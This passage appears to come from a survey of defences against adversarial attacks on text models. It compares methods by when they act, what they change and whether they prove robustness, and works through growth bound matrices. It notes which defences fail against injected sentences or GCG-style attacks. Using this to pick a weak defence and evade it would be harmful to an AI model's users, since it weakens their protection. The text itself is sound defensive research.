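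The definition of accuracy under attack varies as well. Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, FreeLB++'s 51.5% on AG News would become about 54%. The difference grows as clean accuracy falls. A model that classifies 80% of clean texts correctly, and still gets 90% of those right under attack, would score 90% by this measure and 72% by the benchmark's.

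*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) goes beyond word substitutions and compares forms of adversarial training for models that rank search results or rate answers. Training with PGD, or on texts altered by HotFlip or GCG, did not reliably protect these models against injected content. Ranking models given more HotFlip training were sometimes less robust to inserted sentences. A high rank in the 2021 benchmark is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks like Jia and Liang's, which add a sentence and leave the original words unchanged.

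The choice of measure can make progress in certified defences look larger than it is. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words and takes a vote, as CERT-ED does, but varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. Long texts can usually lose a larger share of their words without changing label, so using one rate for all texts wastes some robustness. The proof is harder because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the rate.

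The paper reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which may correspond to only a few more edits. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, allowing ten substitutions instead of five multiplies the number of variants by about $10^{29}$.

### Five criteria for every case

The benchmark covers less than half of the defences described so far, but all of them can be compared by how they work. The next table uses five criteria:

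1. When does the defence act: during training, on each submitted text, or both?
2. Does it change the training data, the loss, the input, the model's internal representation or the decision rule?
3. What must the defender know or assume about the perturbations?
4. Did researchers measure its robustness or prove it?
5. May it refuse to answer, for instance by flagging a text?

The last column combines the main labels that Goyal et al., Li et al. and Wang et al. assign to each method. "None" means that none of the three classifies the method, in several cases because it is newer.

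| Defence | When | What changes | Known or assumed | Evidence | May refuse | Published categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Training | Data | An attack program | Measured | No | Adversarial training |
| FreeLB, FreeLB++ | Training | Loss | Nothing | Measured | No | Adversarial training |
| ASCC | Training | Loss | Synonyms | Measured | No | Adversarial training, perturbation control, certification |
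| iAdv-Text | Training | Loss | Nothing | Measured on clean text only | No | Perturbation control |
| InfoBERT | Training | Loss | Nothing | Measured | No | Adversarial training, regularisation |
| Interval bound propagation | Training | Loss | Synonyms or typos | Proved | No | Certification |
| PuRe | Both | Representation | Nothing | Measured | No | None |
| Spelling corrector | Each text | Input | Kinds of typo | Measured | No | Perturbation control |
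| SEM | Both | Input | Synonyms | Measured | No | Perturbation control |
| RobEn | Both | Input | Kinds of typo | Proved | No | Miscellaneous |
| ADFAR | Both | Data, input | An attack program | Measured | No | Perturbation control |
| FGWS | Each text | Decision rule | Substitutes are rare words | Measured | Yes | None |
| RDE | Each text | Decision rule | Altered texts have unusual features | Measured | Yes | Perturbation control |
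| Sequence Squeezing | Each text | Decision rule | Squeezing changes the score | Measured | Yes | Perturbation control |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | Each text | Decision rule | Synonyms | Measured | Yes | Perturbation control |
| DNE | Both | Loss, decision rule | Synonyms | Measured | No | Adversarial training, perturbation control |
| SAFER | Both | Data, decision rule | Synonyms | Proved | No | Certification, perturbation control |
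| RanMASK | Both | Data, decision rule | Number of changed words | Proved if enough words are hidden | No | Certification |
| Perplexity filter | Each text | Decision rule | Attacks are improbable text | Measured | Yes | None |
| Paraphrasing | Each text | Input | Nothing | Measured | No | None |
| Erase-and-check | Each text | Decision rule | Position and length of added text | Proved | Yes | None |
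| SmoothLLM | Each text | Decision rule | Attacks are fragile | Proved for fragile attacks | No | None |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Each text | Input, decision rule | Number of replaced words | Proved for classification only | No | None |
| Hybrid with router | Both | Representation, decision rule | Type of input, to set limits | Measured | Yes | None |

ASCC and interval bound propagation with synonyms differ in only one of the five criteria, the evidence. Both change the loss during training and need a synonym list. By contrast, the methods under perturbation control have little in common. iAdv-Text works only during training, the spelling corrector rewrites each submitted text, and RDE leaves the text unchanged but may reject it instead of labelling it.

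Methods can also be grouped by whether they make random changes. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) has a category for methods based on random noise and appears to cite SAFER and DNE there. It separates methods that draw statistical conclusions from the predictions, which can yield a certificate, from methods that only combine the predictions. This keeps SAFER and DNE together, as their mechanism suggests, and treats whether a method offers a proof as a further distinction.

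### How one method can fit all three categories

The three main labels describe different aspects of a defence. Adversarial training is a procedure in which the defender looks for inputs or embeddings that raise the loss and trains on them. Perturbation control refers to what the defence acts on, which may be an altered text or the direction of a shift. Certification is evidence in the form of a proof.

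A small extension of RobEn would fit all three categories. The earlier three-word sentence has only eight possible RobEn encodings, whatever typos an attacker makes. At each training step, a developer could compute the loss for all eight and train on the worst, which would be adversarial training with the inner maximum solved exactly. The encoder replaces altered words before the classifier reads them, which is perturbation control as Goyal and colleagues use the term for SEM. If the trained classifier labels all eight encodings correctly, the developer also has a certificate for that sentence.

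The three parts do not conflict, and any two can be used without the third. Removing the training step gives RobEn as Jones and colleagues tested it. Without the final check, the model would be just as robust, but there would be no proof of its robustness.

### A worked example: growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud present their 2025 method, Growth Bound Matrices (GBM), as regularisation, robust training and certification. The method limits how fast a model's outputs can change. If $F_i$ is an output and $x_j$ an input, the entry $M_{ij}$ of the matrix is an upper limit on the size of the derivative, wherever in its domain the input lies:

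$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \leq M_{ij} \quad \text{for all } x .$$

A shift of the inputs by $\delta$ can then change the output by only a limited amount:

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

Suppose a positive output means a positive review, the output is 1.5 and the limits for two inputs are 0.2 and 0.5. A synonym that shifts the inputs by 1 and −2 can change the output by at most $0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2$. The output stays at 0.3 or above, so the synonym can't change the prediction.

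Training adds the sum of all entries to the ordinary loss $L_{\text{ce}}$, with a weight $\beta$:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{ce}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} .$$

Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for an LSTM, a convolutional network and S4, a state space model that also reads text step by step. Each step of S4 is linear, so its derivatives are constant and the limits are exact. An LSTM's derivatives vary, so the method requires their smallest and largest values over the whole domain. Each architecture needs its own derivation, as with interval bound propagation.

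The inequality is proven, but for an LSTM it covers only one step of the network, and a film review takes hundreds. As a simplified example, suppose an LSTM's hidden state is a single number, its separate memory cell is ignored, and every embedding can shift by 1. If the inequality limits the change in the state to 0.5 times the shift in the current word's embedding plus 0.9 times the change carried over from the previous word, the state can change by up to 0.5 after one word and by up to $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$ after two. By the fifth word the limit exceeds 2, which rules nothing out because an LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. If training lowered the two factors to 0.1 and 0.2, the change could never exceed 0.125, and a certificate would be much easier to obtain.

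Minimising the matrix makes the model less sensitive. Bouri and Saoud write that this certifies that predictions stay the same, but a certificate also requires showing, for each review, that the largest possible change is smaller than the correct label's lead.

By the five criteria, GBM acts during training and changes the loss. Training needs no synonym list, but certifying the model would require one, because the defender would have to know how far each substitute moves the embedding. The reported robustness is measured rather than certified, and the model returns an answer for every input.

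Wang and colleagues' scheme would place GBM under regularisation, since GBM adds a loss term and uses neither adversarial examples nor a fixed synonym list in training. GBM doesn't fit Goyal and colleagues' definition of adversarial training, because its training generates no perturbed inputs. It would count as certification if someone carried the limits through every step of the network and reported how many test reviews pass.
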